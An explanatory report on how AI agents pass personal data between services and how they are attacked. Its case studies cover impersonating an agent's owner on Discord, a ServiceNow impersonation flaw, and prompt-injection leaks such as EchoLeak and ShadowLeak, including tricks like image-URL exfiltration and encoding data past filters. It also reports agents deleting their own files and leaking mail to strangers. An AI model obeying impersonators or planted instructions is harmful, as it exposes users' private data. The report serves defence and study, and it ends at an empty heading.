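# AI agents and personal data: spoofing, impersonation and unauthorised access across services

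## How an AI agent obtains and passes on personal data

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through tools and online services to reach a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits for the next message, an agent can search a mailbox, fill in a form or pay a bill. These tasks nearly always require personal data, and the agent often has to fetch it from one organisation and give it to another. At each handover, someone can impersonate one of the parties or misuse the agent's access.

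Suppose Maria's family doctor has referred her to a heart specialist. She asks her assistant to book a cardiology appointment, send the clinic her last ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and pay the 50-euro deposit. The assistant is an agent, and Maria is its user, the person it acts for. To do this, it has to use several services, meaning organisations' systems that it asks to provide data or take action.

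### One errand, six boundaries

Maria first logs in to the assistant, which may require a password, a fingerprint or just an unlocked phone. Anyone else who gets past this login can start the same errand.

The agent searches Maria's mailbox first, because the referral letter should name the clinic. With the search request, it sends the mail provider an access token, a string the provider issued earlier that lets whoever holds it make certain requests for a limited time. The provider returns the letter, which contains the clinic's address but also Maria's date of birth, insurance number and suspected diagnosis. The agent then uses a separate token to get her calendar entries for the next two weeks from the calendar provider. It needs only the times when she is free, but it also receives the titles of her entries, which include a job interview and her son's therapy sessions.

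The agent presents another token to the health-record service and asks for the latest ECG. It gets a file with the tracing, Maria's name and patient number, and a doctor's comments.

So far the agent has been receiving data. To book an appointment, it sends the clinic's booking agent Maria's name, date of birth, phone number, reason for the visit, preferred times and ECG. The booking agent replies with an appointment, a booking number and a request for the deposit. Maria has never been a patient there, so she has no account with the clinic and no token that it would recognise. A clinic in this position might accept a name and date of birth, which identify Maria but don't prove that she sent the agent.

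At the last boundary, Maria approves the payment, and the payment provider receives the amount, the clinic's details and the booking number. ChatGPT Wallet already works roughly this way. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a substitute card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant gets the real ones. Once Maria has paid, her agent returns to the calendar to enter the appointment, which requires permission to write as well as read.

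Another company may see nearly all of this. Whatever the agent reads becomes part of its language model's input, and that model may run on another company's servers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025) points out that some agents send data to the cloud because the most powerful models need the computing power there. Maria sees a confirmation at the end but may never see the search terms, the calendar entries or the exact message to the clinic.

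### Who is asking, for whom, and with what permission

Before the health-record service releases the ECG, it must establish who is asking for it, on whose behalf, and with what permission. Every party in the chain, including Maria's agent, must establish the same three things. If an agent claiming to be the clinic's booking agent asks for Maria's insurance number, her agent needs to know whether it really is the booking agent, whether it acts for the clinic she chose, and whether she has agreed to share the number.

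Authentication means checking that a party is who or what it claims to be. The record service authenticates Maria when she logs in, and it can separately authenticate the software that later asks for her data. Authorisation means deciding what an authenticated party may do. For example, Maria's agent may read test results but may not order a repeat prescription. Delegation combines the two. Maria grants the agent a limited part of her authority, and the service still identifies the agent as a separate party, so it can log the agent's actions as "the assistant, for Maria".

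If Maria gives the agent her password, the bank can't see that she has delegated access and would wrongly attribute the agent's requests to Maria herself. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that a bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer, and that the agent has the same permissions and no separate audit trail.

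The common way to delegate without a password is OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one application access data at another. An ordinary grant runs like this:

1. Maria chooses "connect my health records" in the assistant. The assistant sends her browser to the record service's own website, with a request that names the assistant, a return address and the scope it wants, meaning the set of actions or data that the token will permit.
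2. Maria logs in on that website. The assistant never sees her password.
3. The service shows her which application is asking and for what, and she approves.
4. The service sends her browser back to the return address with a one-time code that soon expires.
5. The assistant's server passes the code directly to the service, along with a secret that ties it to the application that began the exchange. In return it gets an access token, and often a second token with which it can renew the first without troubling Maria again.
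6. The agent attaches the access token to each request. The service checks that the token is valid, unexpired and wide enough in scope, then returns the ECG or refuses. Maria can withdraw the grant later.

This establishes permission fairly well. It is less effective at establishing who is asking, because most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, including a thief. The token also doesn't record why the agent wants the ECG, so the record service can't distinguish a request that follows from Maria's errand from one that a stranger has talked the agent into making.

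### What MCP and A2A connect

Two newer standards sit around these grants. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources, a tool being a function that the agent can call, such as reading a calendar. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents of different organisations find and message each other. In Maria's case MCP could link her agent to the mailbox, calendar and record service, and A2A could carry the conversation with the clinic's booking agent. (In banking the same abbreviation usually means an account-to-account payment.)

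Neither MCP nor A2A settles the three questions by itself. The AI company Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 without a built-in way to authorise requests. Later revisions added one based on OAuth but left it optional, so developers have applied it unevenly, according to Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief. They add that neither standard includes a framework for consent or requires limits on the data that passes through.

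A careful developer can add protections that the standard leaves out. The payments company GoCardless runs an MCP server through which a business's agent can set up a Direct Debit or take a one-off bank payment. Its *What we learned building the UK's first agentic bank payment* (2026) describes two tokens. One authenticates the business and never enters the text that the agent's model reads. The other lasts for a single payer's session and goes only to a form that GoCardless displays inside the chat. The payer types their name, address and account number into that form, and the agent receives only a status such as "payer confirmed". GoCardless staff tried to break the demonstration in almost 400 conversations, using fairly simple tricks such as nonsense text, invented emergencies and false claims to be employees, and each time the agent declined or went back to its task. Keeping bank details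 from the agent is probably a stronger protection than its refusals, because it then has no details to leak.

### How agents differ from older linked accounts

People have for years linked accounts so that a budgeting app can read bank transactions or a travel site can write to a calendar. Developers fixed those requests in advance, so anyone with the code could list all the data the app would ever ask for. With an agent, the Future of Privacy Forum observes, the user sets the task, but neither the user nor the designers specify how to accomplish it. If the mailbox holds no referral letter, Maria's agent might try her insurer's website or write to her doctor. Because nobody can say beforehand exactly which data the task will need, it is tempting to grant the agent broad access at the outset.

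A budgeting app also treats the contents of a bank statement only as data to store and add up. An agent's language model, by contrast, receives Maria's request, the referral letter and the clinic's reply all as text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. An outsider who can get a sentence in front of the agent can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

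An agent can also collect a large amount of personal data in one place. Maria's bank holds her transactions, the clinic holds her heart tracings and the calendar company holds her movements, but her agent can read all of them together. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access across such areas can infer cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks, even if the user never disclosed these things.

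The convenience of mixing data has already led OpenAI to change ChatGPT. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026), OpenAI promised a separate space from which health information would never flow into other chats. But early users had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside that space. OpenAI therefore now lets ChatGPT draw on linked medical records in any conversation, for instance to allow for a dietary restriction when it suggests a restaurant (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, July 2026). ChatGPT asks permission first by default, but the user can choose "always allow" to stop the prompts. OpenAI says further checks apply before ChatGPT takes an action in another linked service that could disclose health information.

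### Agents already linked to banks and health records

Americans who use that service can connect Apple Health and records from US hospital systems. To link the records, they sign in to each provider's portal, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health*. Amazon's Health AI comes closer to doing Maria's errand. It fetches patients' records through state health information exchanges, answers questions about them and helps to book appointments, as Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports.

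OpenAI announced in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT can link to more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. ChatGPT can see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. xAI's Grok Bot added a similar read-only link through Plaid in September 2026 and does not receive the user's bank login, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026).

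According to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*, Meta's agent Muse connects to services including Google Workspace, OpenTable and Apple Health, and asks for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, but not for tasks that Meta considers low-risk. Muse can use an ordinary login for services it has no connection to. When the reviewer in TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse AI agent* asked it to buy a pair of shorts, it asked for his Amazon login. Meta says that such passwords go straight into secure storage, and that the system enters them in the browser without showing them to the agent. This does not help the shop distinguish the agent from its customer.

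The National Law Review reports that in October 2026 the US banks JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Charles Schwab each said they do not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Customers can still share read-only data through approved connections. Wells Fargo permits agents at the customer's own risk. Banks have a financial motive for restricting agents as well as a security one, since agents that move idle cash to better-paying accounts could cost them an estimated $47 billion a year.

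### The risks that regulators name

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO, listed eight risks in its January 2026 report on agents:

- uncertainty over which company in the supply chain is the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and which is a processor working on its behalf;
- more automated decisions, as agents take on more complex tasks;
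- purposes so broad that they cover almost anything a general-purpose agent might do;
- processing of personal data beyond what the task needs;
- unintended use or inference of especially sensitive data, such as data about health;
- complexity that makes it harder for people to see what happens to their data and to exercise their rights;
- new threats to cyber security;
- the concentration of personal data in personal assistants.

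Maria's errand raises most of these risks. An agent that needed only her free hours also received her calendar titles, although UK law limits processing to the data that a purpose requires. If her agent attached the wrong ECG, she might struggle to find out which company had to correct it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* adds that an agent can pass invented but plausible information to databases and other agents, and that agents exchanging messages that no person sees will make data harder to trace. The regulator is starting to see such risks in current systems and expects them to grow unless somebody acts to reduce them.

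*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published by the Spanish regulator AEPD in February 2026, notes that many tasks are impossible unless the agent can use the user's credentials. If the agent has excessive permissions, an intruder can use it to move from one system to the next. The guide also warns that credentials a user supplied for one purpose should not be accessible through the agent's memory when credentials are requested for another. An agent might also give consent or enter into a contract in the user's name, by mistake or under attack. The technical accounts that agents need multiply until an organisation can hardly monitor or revoke them all.

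According to the AEPD, these weaknesses depend on how an organisation configures the system and are not inherent in agents. Its guide suggests first asking what the law would require if a human office assistant or a travel agency did the same job with the same data. The guide does not cover domestic use, so its advice applies more directly to the clinic and its booking agent than to Maria at home.

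Attackers can exploit these exchanges in two basic ways. In spoofing, they fake an identifier, such as a sender's address or a tool's description, so that a message seems to come from someone else. In impersonation, they act as another party so that the receiver cannot tell the attacker from the real party. Both can happen at any point along Maria's route.

| Boundary | Whom an attacker can fake | Possible result |
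|---|---|---|
| Maria and her agent | Maria | The agent runs errands on her accounts for a stranger |
| Agent and mailbox | The clinic or doctor, as sender of an email | The agent picks up a false address or a planted instruction |
| Agent and calendar | The organiser of an invitation | The agent reads planted text or accepts a false appointment |
| Agent and health-record service | The agent, or the tool that connects it to the service | A stranger obtains Maria's records |
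| Agent and clinic's booking agent | Maria, her agent or the booking agent | The ECG goes to a stranger, or a stranger books in Maria's name |
| Agent and payment provider | The clinic as payee, or Maria's agent | The deposit goes to the wrong account, or Maria faces a charge she did not intend |

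## People who pose as the agent's user

Maria's agent already holds the tokens for her mailbox, calendar and health records. A stranger who wants her ECG doesn't have to steal a token or guess a password if he can send the agent a message that it mistakes for hers. He often has several ways to try, because many agents accept messages through an app, a chat service and their own email address. Some are also in group channels where other people talk to them.

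### How an agent decides whose orders to follow

A language model can only infer who is typing from the text in its input. A program around the model receives each message, converts it to text, usually adds the sender's name, and places it in the input with standing instructions that name the user, such as "you work for Maria". The model processes the message and instructions together and produces a reply or an action. Unless a developer has added a separate check, whether the agent obeys depends on how the model interprets the text.

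The information an agent gets about a sender depends on how the message arrives. On Discord, a chat service, each account has a display name that its holder can change at any time and an account ID that stays the same. An email shows a name, which the sender chooses, and an address, which the sender can fake if the receiving mail system doesn't check it. In a group channel, Maria's messages arrive mixed with messages from her colleagues and perhaps from other agents. Anyone can also write "this is Maria, I'm using my husband's phone".

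A display name, or a message that says "this is Maria", is only a claim about who is writing. To authenticate Maria as the user, the agent or the program around it would need evidence that a stranger can't easily produce, such as a login, a code from her phone or a signature made with a secret key. An account ID is better evidence than a display name, because the platform attaches it to messages after the account holder has logged in. The ID is about as reliable as that login, and it helps only if someone has told the agent which ID is Maria's.

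### Six live agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people try to exploit this. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to messaging services, memory files and tools. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to a Discord server. It could run any command on that machine and rewrite its own instruction files. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail. Each agent had one user, whom the paper calls its owner, and nobody else had authority over it.

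One researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and referred the researcher to its user, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account ID had not changed and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash could not see the earlier conversation and took the researcher for Chris. It followed orders to shut down, to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and to hand over administrative access.

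In the first channel, Ash could see the same ID under two names, which exposed the researcher. The ID would have exposed the researcher in the private channel too, but there Ash had only a name, which matched the user's. After the two weeks were over, another researcher used the same method to get Ash to email an invented accusation against a named man to its entire contact list. Within minutes, recipients were asking about it.

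A stranger could read Ash's mail without using a false name. Another researcher complained that his emails to Ash kept getting lost. The agent's mail software was faulty, and Ash apologised. He then moved to a private channel, where Ash had no memory of the exchange, so he pasted in a copy. He asked for a list of his own emails and got it. Next he mentioned related emails from colleagues, said he was running out of time, and asked for a table of everything since the previous day. Ash sent him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him, with senders, subjects and message numbers. When he also asked for the text of the messages, Ash gave him nine that were unrelated to him.

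Ash gave the man Chris's level of access even though it had no reason to think he was Chris. This was a failure of authorisation more than of authentication. Doug and Mira also ran file commands and transferred data for people with no authority over them, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its user, Andy, but disclosed Andy's private email address while refusing.

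For a test with more sensitive data, the researchers gave Jarvis a fictional user, Daniel Varga, and put his social security number, bank account number and health details into ordinary-looking correspondence. Jarvis refused a direct request for the social security number, but when the requester asked for the whole email, Jarvis passed it on with the number still in it. The requester had introduced himself with a made-up project, mentioned Daniel by name and claimed to have a deadline. He first got a list of six emails, which grew to 18 after he asked Jarvis to check that it was complete. The longer list included a personal letter about Daniel's health and a new relationship.

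Jarvis apparently reacted to the words "social security number" rather than to a stranger reading Daniel's mail. If it had first considered whether this person was allowed to see the mailbox, it would have refused both requests. Benchmarks of over-disclosure usually test whether an agent sends too much to a legitimate recipient, but this recipient had no right to any of the information.

Shapira and colleagues trace these failures to how the agents work. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner but give the model no way to verify the owner's identity. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. Researchers with no authority over Ash also persuaded it to wipe its own email setup. When they reproached it for a real privacy violation, it agreed to leave the Discord server, but it dropped that plan as soon as Chris told it to stay.

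### What the agents resisted

The agents also resisted several attempts at manipulation. One researcher sent more than 14 variations of messages formatted to look like administrator commands, and the agent replied that such tags carry no authority. Another emailed an agent to ask for a message with a forged sender address. It refused, even after she explained that the exercise was harmless. Jarvis, which had already disclosed Daniel's emails, refused to alter them. The requester claimed that the bank account number was wrong and pointed out that Jarvis could edit the stored messages directly, but it used only the normal email functions.

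In a more elaborate attempt, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be Andy. He said an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts and asked them to ignore the "fake" Andy for now. Both agents correctly refused. They then asked Andy on Discord whether he was really Andy and accepted his yes as proof, but a thief who controlled the account would have given the same answer. The agents also reassured each other, although both were relying on the same Discord account and neither had checked it independently.

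They rejected every other form of proof that the researcher offered, including a photograph. That was sensible, since he controlled the evidence. But a real Andy who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain their trust.

In one case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira complied, but Doug refused. When the agents later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the requests followed a pattern, and Mira said it would stop complying with them.

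These case studies don't show how often such attacks succeed. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so one success was enough. Several of them had tried to pose as the owner and failed before someone succeeded through a new channel, and the paper does not record every failed attempt. The results also don't allow a fair comparison of the two models, because the attacks were different. The agents that gave away mailboxes and accepted the false Chris ran on Kimi K2.5, and those that rejected the stolen-account story ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

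The setup was an early prototype with many faults, and its agents had wider permissions than a cautious company would grant. I expect a commercial assistant to do better on some of these tests. Still, most of the attacks required only ordinary conversation and some persistence, so an attacker wouldn't need much technical skill to try them.

### A controlled test that hit a ceiling

Measuring the effect of a false identity means putting the same request to the same model with and without the false claim. Zhang and Ma (2026) tried this in *MEMARENA*, as part of a benchmark for personal assistants that remember their users' conversations. They simulated 50 people talking to each other and to their assistants for 15 days, then had other people put questions to a user's assistant. The asker should not learn the answer to 73 of these questions and is allowed to learn the answer to 71.

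The impersonation test added a false claim to each of the 73 questions that the assistant should decline. The asker claimed to be the user or to have the user's permission. The model's input contained the conversations that held the answer. It also still contained the asker's real name, which was a reason to doubt a claim to be the user. The table gives the share of the 73 questions on which each model disclosed the protected fact.

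| Model | No false claim | Asker claims to be the user | Asker claims the user's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 94.1% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.1% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

The false claims could hardly increase disclosure, because both models already disclosed nearly everything. The small differences are within the random variation between runs. A language model graded the answers. A second grader put Mistral's starting disclosure rate lower, at 82.6%, and by its scores the false claims did make Mistral disclose more. But the two graders disagreed even about the direction of the change when the asker posed as the user, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Measuring it would require an assistant that normally withholds facts from strangers.

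Two other results from the benchmark are more informative about defences. Zhang and Ma varied how much they told Qwen3-8B about the asker, from nothing to a name and a list of the user's contacts that showed how close each one was to the user. The disclosure rate stayed between 94% and 98%. They then added the correct decision, allow or deny, to the input of five models. The models still disclosed the protected fact in 71% to 99% of the cases marked "deny".

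When the assistants had to search their own memory for the answer, they disclosed protected facts in at most 19% of cases, because they rarely found the fact. They almost never refused because the speaker lacked permission. All five models were small enough to run on a personal device (0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters), and the conversations were synthetic. Larger models may well disclose less. The benchmark did not test any method of verifying the speaker.

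### An email address in place of a login

In the laboratory tests, the model had to recognise its user. ServiceNow, which makes software for handling staff requests such as support tickets and equipment orders, used ordinary program code to identify users instead, but an outsider could still pass for an employee. The flaw became public in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420.

AppOmni, the security firm that discovered the flaw, explains that employees can reach ServiceNow's chatbot from outside services such as Slack. The outside service first authenticates itself with a secret, in effect a password between programs. ServiceNow then links the person who is writing to a ServiceNow account, and the chatbot acts with that account's permissions. When ServiceNow added connections for AI agents, it used the same secret for every customer and matched people to accounts by email address alone. Anyone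 who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could write to the chatbot as that administrator. This bypassed the customer's normal login, including any second factor such as a code from a phone.

An attacker needed only an email address and a secret that worked on every customer's system.

AppOmni thinks the flaw would have done fairly little harm without AI agents, partly because the attacker couldn't read the replies, which went to a preset address. But ServiceNow supplied its customers with an agent that could create any kind of record. In a demonstration, AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello posed as an administrator and had this agent create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before acting, but it asked Costello, the impersonator, who could approve without seeing the question.

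ServiceNow describes the flaw with more restraint in its entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). The company states that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. It rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and does not mention the shared secret or the email addresses. The two accounts are compatible, but AppOmni's claim that this was the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found deserves some caution because the firm sells protection for ServiceNow's agents.

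AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves, according to The Hacker News (2026). The corrected versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. ServiceNow also replaced the shared credentials and removed the agent Costello had used. The update does not correct any of the same mistakes that customers may have made in their own agents and connections.

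The Hacker News reported that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw, but Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether someone spoofed the user. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar internet address.

### Ways to verify the sender

Shapira and colleagues suggest that on Discord, the agent's instructions should include the user's account ID as well as the display name. Ash could then have compared IDs in the new private channel, and the false Chris would probably have failed. This change takes almost no effort, but Maria's agent would need a stable ID for every route by which she contacts it, and some routes may not offer one. The ID also gives no protection if someone takes over her account or picks up her unlocked phone. And if the model compares the IDs itself, a persuasive message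 might still lead it to make an exception.

Developers can avoid that last problem by making the check outside the model. Ordinary program code reads the ID that the platform supplied, looks up what the sender is allowed to do, and gives the model only the tools and data those permissions cover. The researcher who obtained 124 email records from Ash would then have failed, however urgent he sounded, because the agent could not have opened the mailbox in a conversation with him. Zhang and Ma's results also support this approach, because models that ignore a plain "deny" in their input can't be relied on to enforce access rules.

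Such code works only if it receives the correct identity, as the ServiceNow flaw showed. AppOmni recommends that companies require a second factor when they link an outside identity to an account. It prefers an authenticator app because criminals can intercept codes sent by text message. It warns that changing the setting is not enough unless the program that makes the link also carries out the check.

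Outside checks also need rules for people who are not the user but have legitimate reasons to contact the agent. If Maria's agent ignored everyone except Maria, the clinic could not ask for her ECG. Someone has to decide what the clinic may request, and for which appointment. Checking the sender also does not help when Maria herself asks her agent to read a letter that contains planted instructions.

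For the most sensitive orders, a developer can require approval through one verified channel. Maria could ask for an appointment by email, for example, but would need to use her fingerprint in the assistant's own app to send the ECG or pay the deposit. The agent has to send the approval request to that app wherever the order came from. ServiceNow's agent asked for approval in the conversation the impersonator had started, so the safeguard didn't work.

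Relying on a single channel to verify users also concentrates the risk. Doug and Mira treated Discord as their verified channel, so anyone who had stolen Andy's account could have vouched for himself there. A second factor on a separate device makes this harder, but if Maria loses her phone, she needs another way to prove who she is. If the provider's recovery process accepts a name and date of birth, an impostor can use that process instead.

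## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Suppose the request came from Maria, and her agent has verified it. The agent searches her mailbox for the referral letter and also opens an email from a stranger. In that email, the stranger has included an instruction for any software reading it to collect Maria's medical letters and send them to an outside address. If the agent complies, it has followed the stranger's instruction even though the stranger never posed as Maria or logged in to anything.

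Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named this attack prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a field meant for data. Both attacks exploit programs that mix trusted and untrusted text. A database programmer can check that a field contains only a date or a number, but an agent's input is ordinary language, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that no such format check works reliably on it.

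### From a planted sentence to a leak

A theft by prompt injection usually takes four steps:

1. An outsider puts text where the agent will read it. Email is the easiest way, because anyone can send one, but a calendar invitation, a shared document or a web page will also do. Maria may not be able to see the text, for instance if it is white on a white background, but the agent still receives it.
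2. The text enters the model's input next to Maria's request, and the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from information, treats it as an order.
3. The agent looks up private data with the access Maria gave it.
4. The data leaves by a route that the agent is allowed to use, such as an email or a web request. Even loading a picture can be enough. The program that loads it sends the picture's address to an outside server, and that address can contain the data.

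Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce forbidden content. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that sells the model, while a prompt injection can harm the user.

### Why a valid token doesn't help

The agent presents a valid token when it requests Maria's ECG for the stranger, so the health-record service releases the file. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program that an unauthorised person tricks into using its legitimate authority for them.

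The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the engineers had given it permission to write. The same directory held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

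Hardy could not blame any particular line of code. The routine that wrote the output was correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer and the system directory, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. The engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. With these, the customer would have passed the compiler a capability for his own output file. He had none for the billing file, so he could not have directed the output there.

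Maria's agent is more vulnerable than the compiler, which did one fixed job and let the customer choose only a file name. An agent plans its own steps, so planted text can change the whole plan. A stronger password, a fingerprint or a token that expires sooner won't prevent this, because the request does come from Maria's agent. Narrower permissions would at least limit the damage by restricting what the agent can access.

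### Three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text an outsider could have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft.

Maria's errand needs all three, because the agent has to read her mail and health record, take in messages from the clinic, and send the clinic her ECG. A mailbox tool that can both read and send meets all three conditions alone. Willison also warns that MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers. No maker can secure the combination a user puts together, even if it can secure its own tool.

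The three conditions describe only theft, but an attacker who wants an agent to submit a resignation, cancel an appointment or make a payment doesn't need it to read anything private. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* recounts an example from OpenAI in which a user asked an agent to write an out-of-office message. While working on it, the agent came across a planted email that told it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI found this attack with its own testing system and says its agent now notices the instruction and asks the user what to do.

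### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and Teams chats. In early 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found that an email from outside the company could make Copilot send out the most sensitive information it had gathered. They named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack worked once the employee asked Copilot a question for which it retrieved the email.

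An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input at that moment, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the mailbox and file storage.

Microsoft had several safeguards, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier, a program trained to sort text, looked for planted instructions. Aim Labs worded the email as if for a human reader, and the classifier let it through. Another filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The browser loaded pictures only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from anywhere. The stolen data could leave through that service as part of a picture's address. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but Aim Labs included an instruction not to mention the email.

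Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, according to Reddy and Gujral. The public notice, CVE-2025-32711, followed on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first prompt injection flaw in a widely used AI product that could leak data without any specific action from the victim and without restrictions on which data could leak. Reddy and Gujral's broader claim, that it is the first known case of prompt injection used for actual data theft from a product in service, is too strong. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and Willison lists similar leaks that researchers had demonstrated in ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and other products since 2023.

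### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's research agent

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. If a user connects Gmail, it can read the mailbox and browse the web during the same task. The security company Radware sent an email with hidden instructions to a test mailbox that also held a personnel message with an employee's full name and address. When the user asked for a report on the day's emails, the agent read both messages and sent the name and address to Radware's server. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't give the number of tests.

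The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when the email claimed that the user wanted this. Radware succeeded after it presented the transfer as an authorised company procedure and had the model encode the data first. The software that carried out the web request then received only an unreadable string, and its restrictions did not block the request.

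EchoLeak sent data out through the employee's browser, where the employer's security software might have noticed it, while ShadowLeak sent it from OpenAI's servers, which an employer can't monitor. Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. It demonstrated the leak only with Gmail, but expects the same method to work through calendar invitations, shared files and chat messages.

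Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

Radware's researchers later found another flaw in ChatGPT and Deep Research, which became public in January 2026 as ZombieAgent. The flaw also let attackers use ChatGPT's memory to keep access over time. *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (OECD, 2026) reports that OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025 and that data thefts had already occurred. An AI system wrote the OECD summary, so the claim about thefts needs confirmation from OpenAI or a victim.

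In a similar demonstration reported by VentureBeat, the security firm PromptArmor targeted Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on files in a folder on the user's computer. PromptArmor planted a file in such a folder, and the agent sent private data out through an Anthropic address that Cowork's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with a small model, Claude Haiku, and with Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. Both this case and EchoLeak show that a list of approved addresses gives little protection if one of them accepts data from anyone or passes it on.

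### How often an agent obeys a planted instruction

These disclosures show that an attack worked, but the wording was chosen and repeatedly improved for that purpose. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured success across 500 README files, the instructions that accompany software, from public projects on GitHub. The researchers added text to each README telling the reader to send a private file to an outside server, then asked an agent to install the software. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could use the computer's files, command line and network connection.

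Kao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data reached their server. They drew 200 of the files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results. The agent sent the data in up to 85% of cases. The programming language and the position of the planted text in the file made little difference.

The type of action mattered more. In a smaller test with seven trials per condition, the agent uploaded the file in six or seven trials when the instruction was in the README or up to two links away, but emailed it in only one or two. Kao and colleagues think safety training may have taught the model to be cautious about email but not about other routes that expose the same data.

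They also suggest letting agents follow links only one level deep, but their results don't support this. An instruction one link away succeeded at least as often as one in the README itself, and success fell only with deeper links.

To compare models, the team built a simulation in which an agent could call functions that would leak data, and counted the calls. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made such a call in 46% to 79% of cases. The simulation measured only whether a model tried to leak data, so these figures aren't comparable with the 85%.

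The team also tested four complete agent systems. All of them tried to follow the planted instructions, but only the one that ran on Claude sent the data. OpenDevin, for instance, found the right file and issued the right command, but its isolated environment blocked outgoing traffic. Kao and colleagues call this a gap in capability rather than a security success. For the file's owner, though, the block is a real defence because it worked after the model had failed.

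Fifteen people each reviewed three README files for clarity, and none of them identified the planted instruction as suspicious either. They might have done better if the researchers had asked them to look for security problems.

The 85% figure does not measure how today's assistants behave, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 is several generations old and the test used documents that an installation agent is supposed to follow. An instruction in an email to send away medical letters stands out more than an extra command in a list of installation steps.

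### Training models to resist

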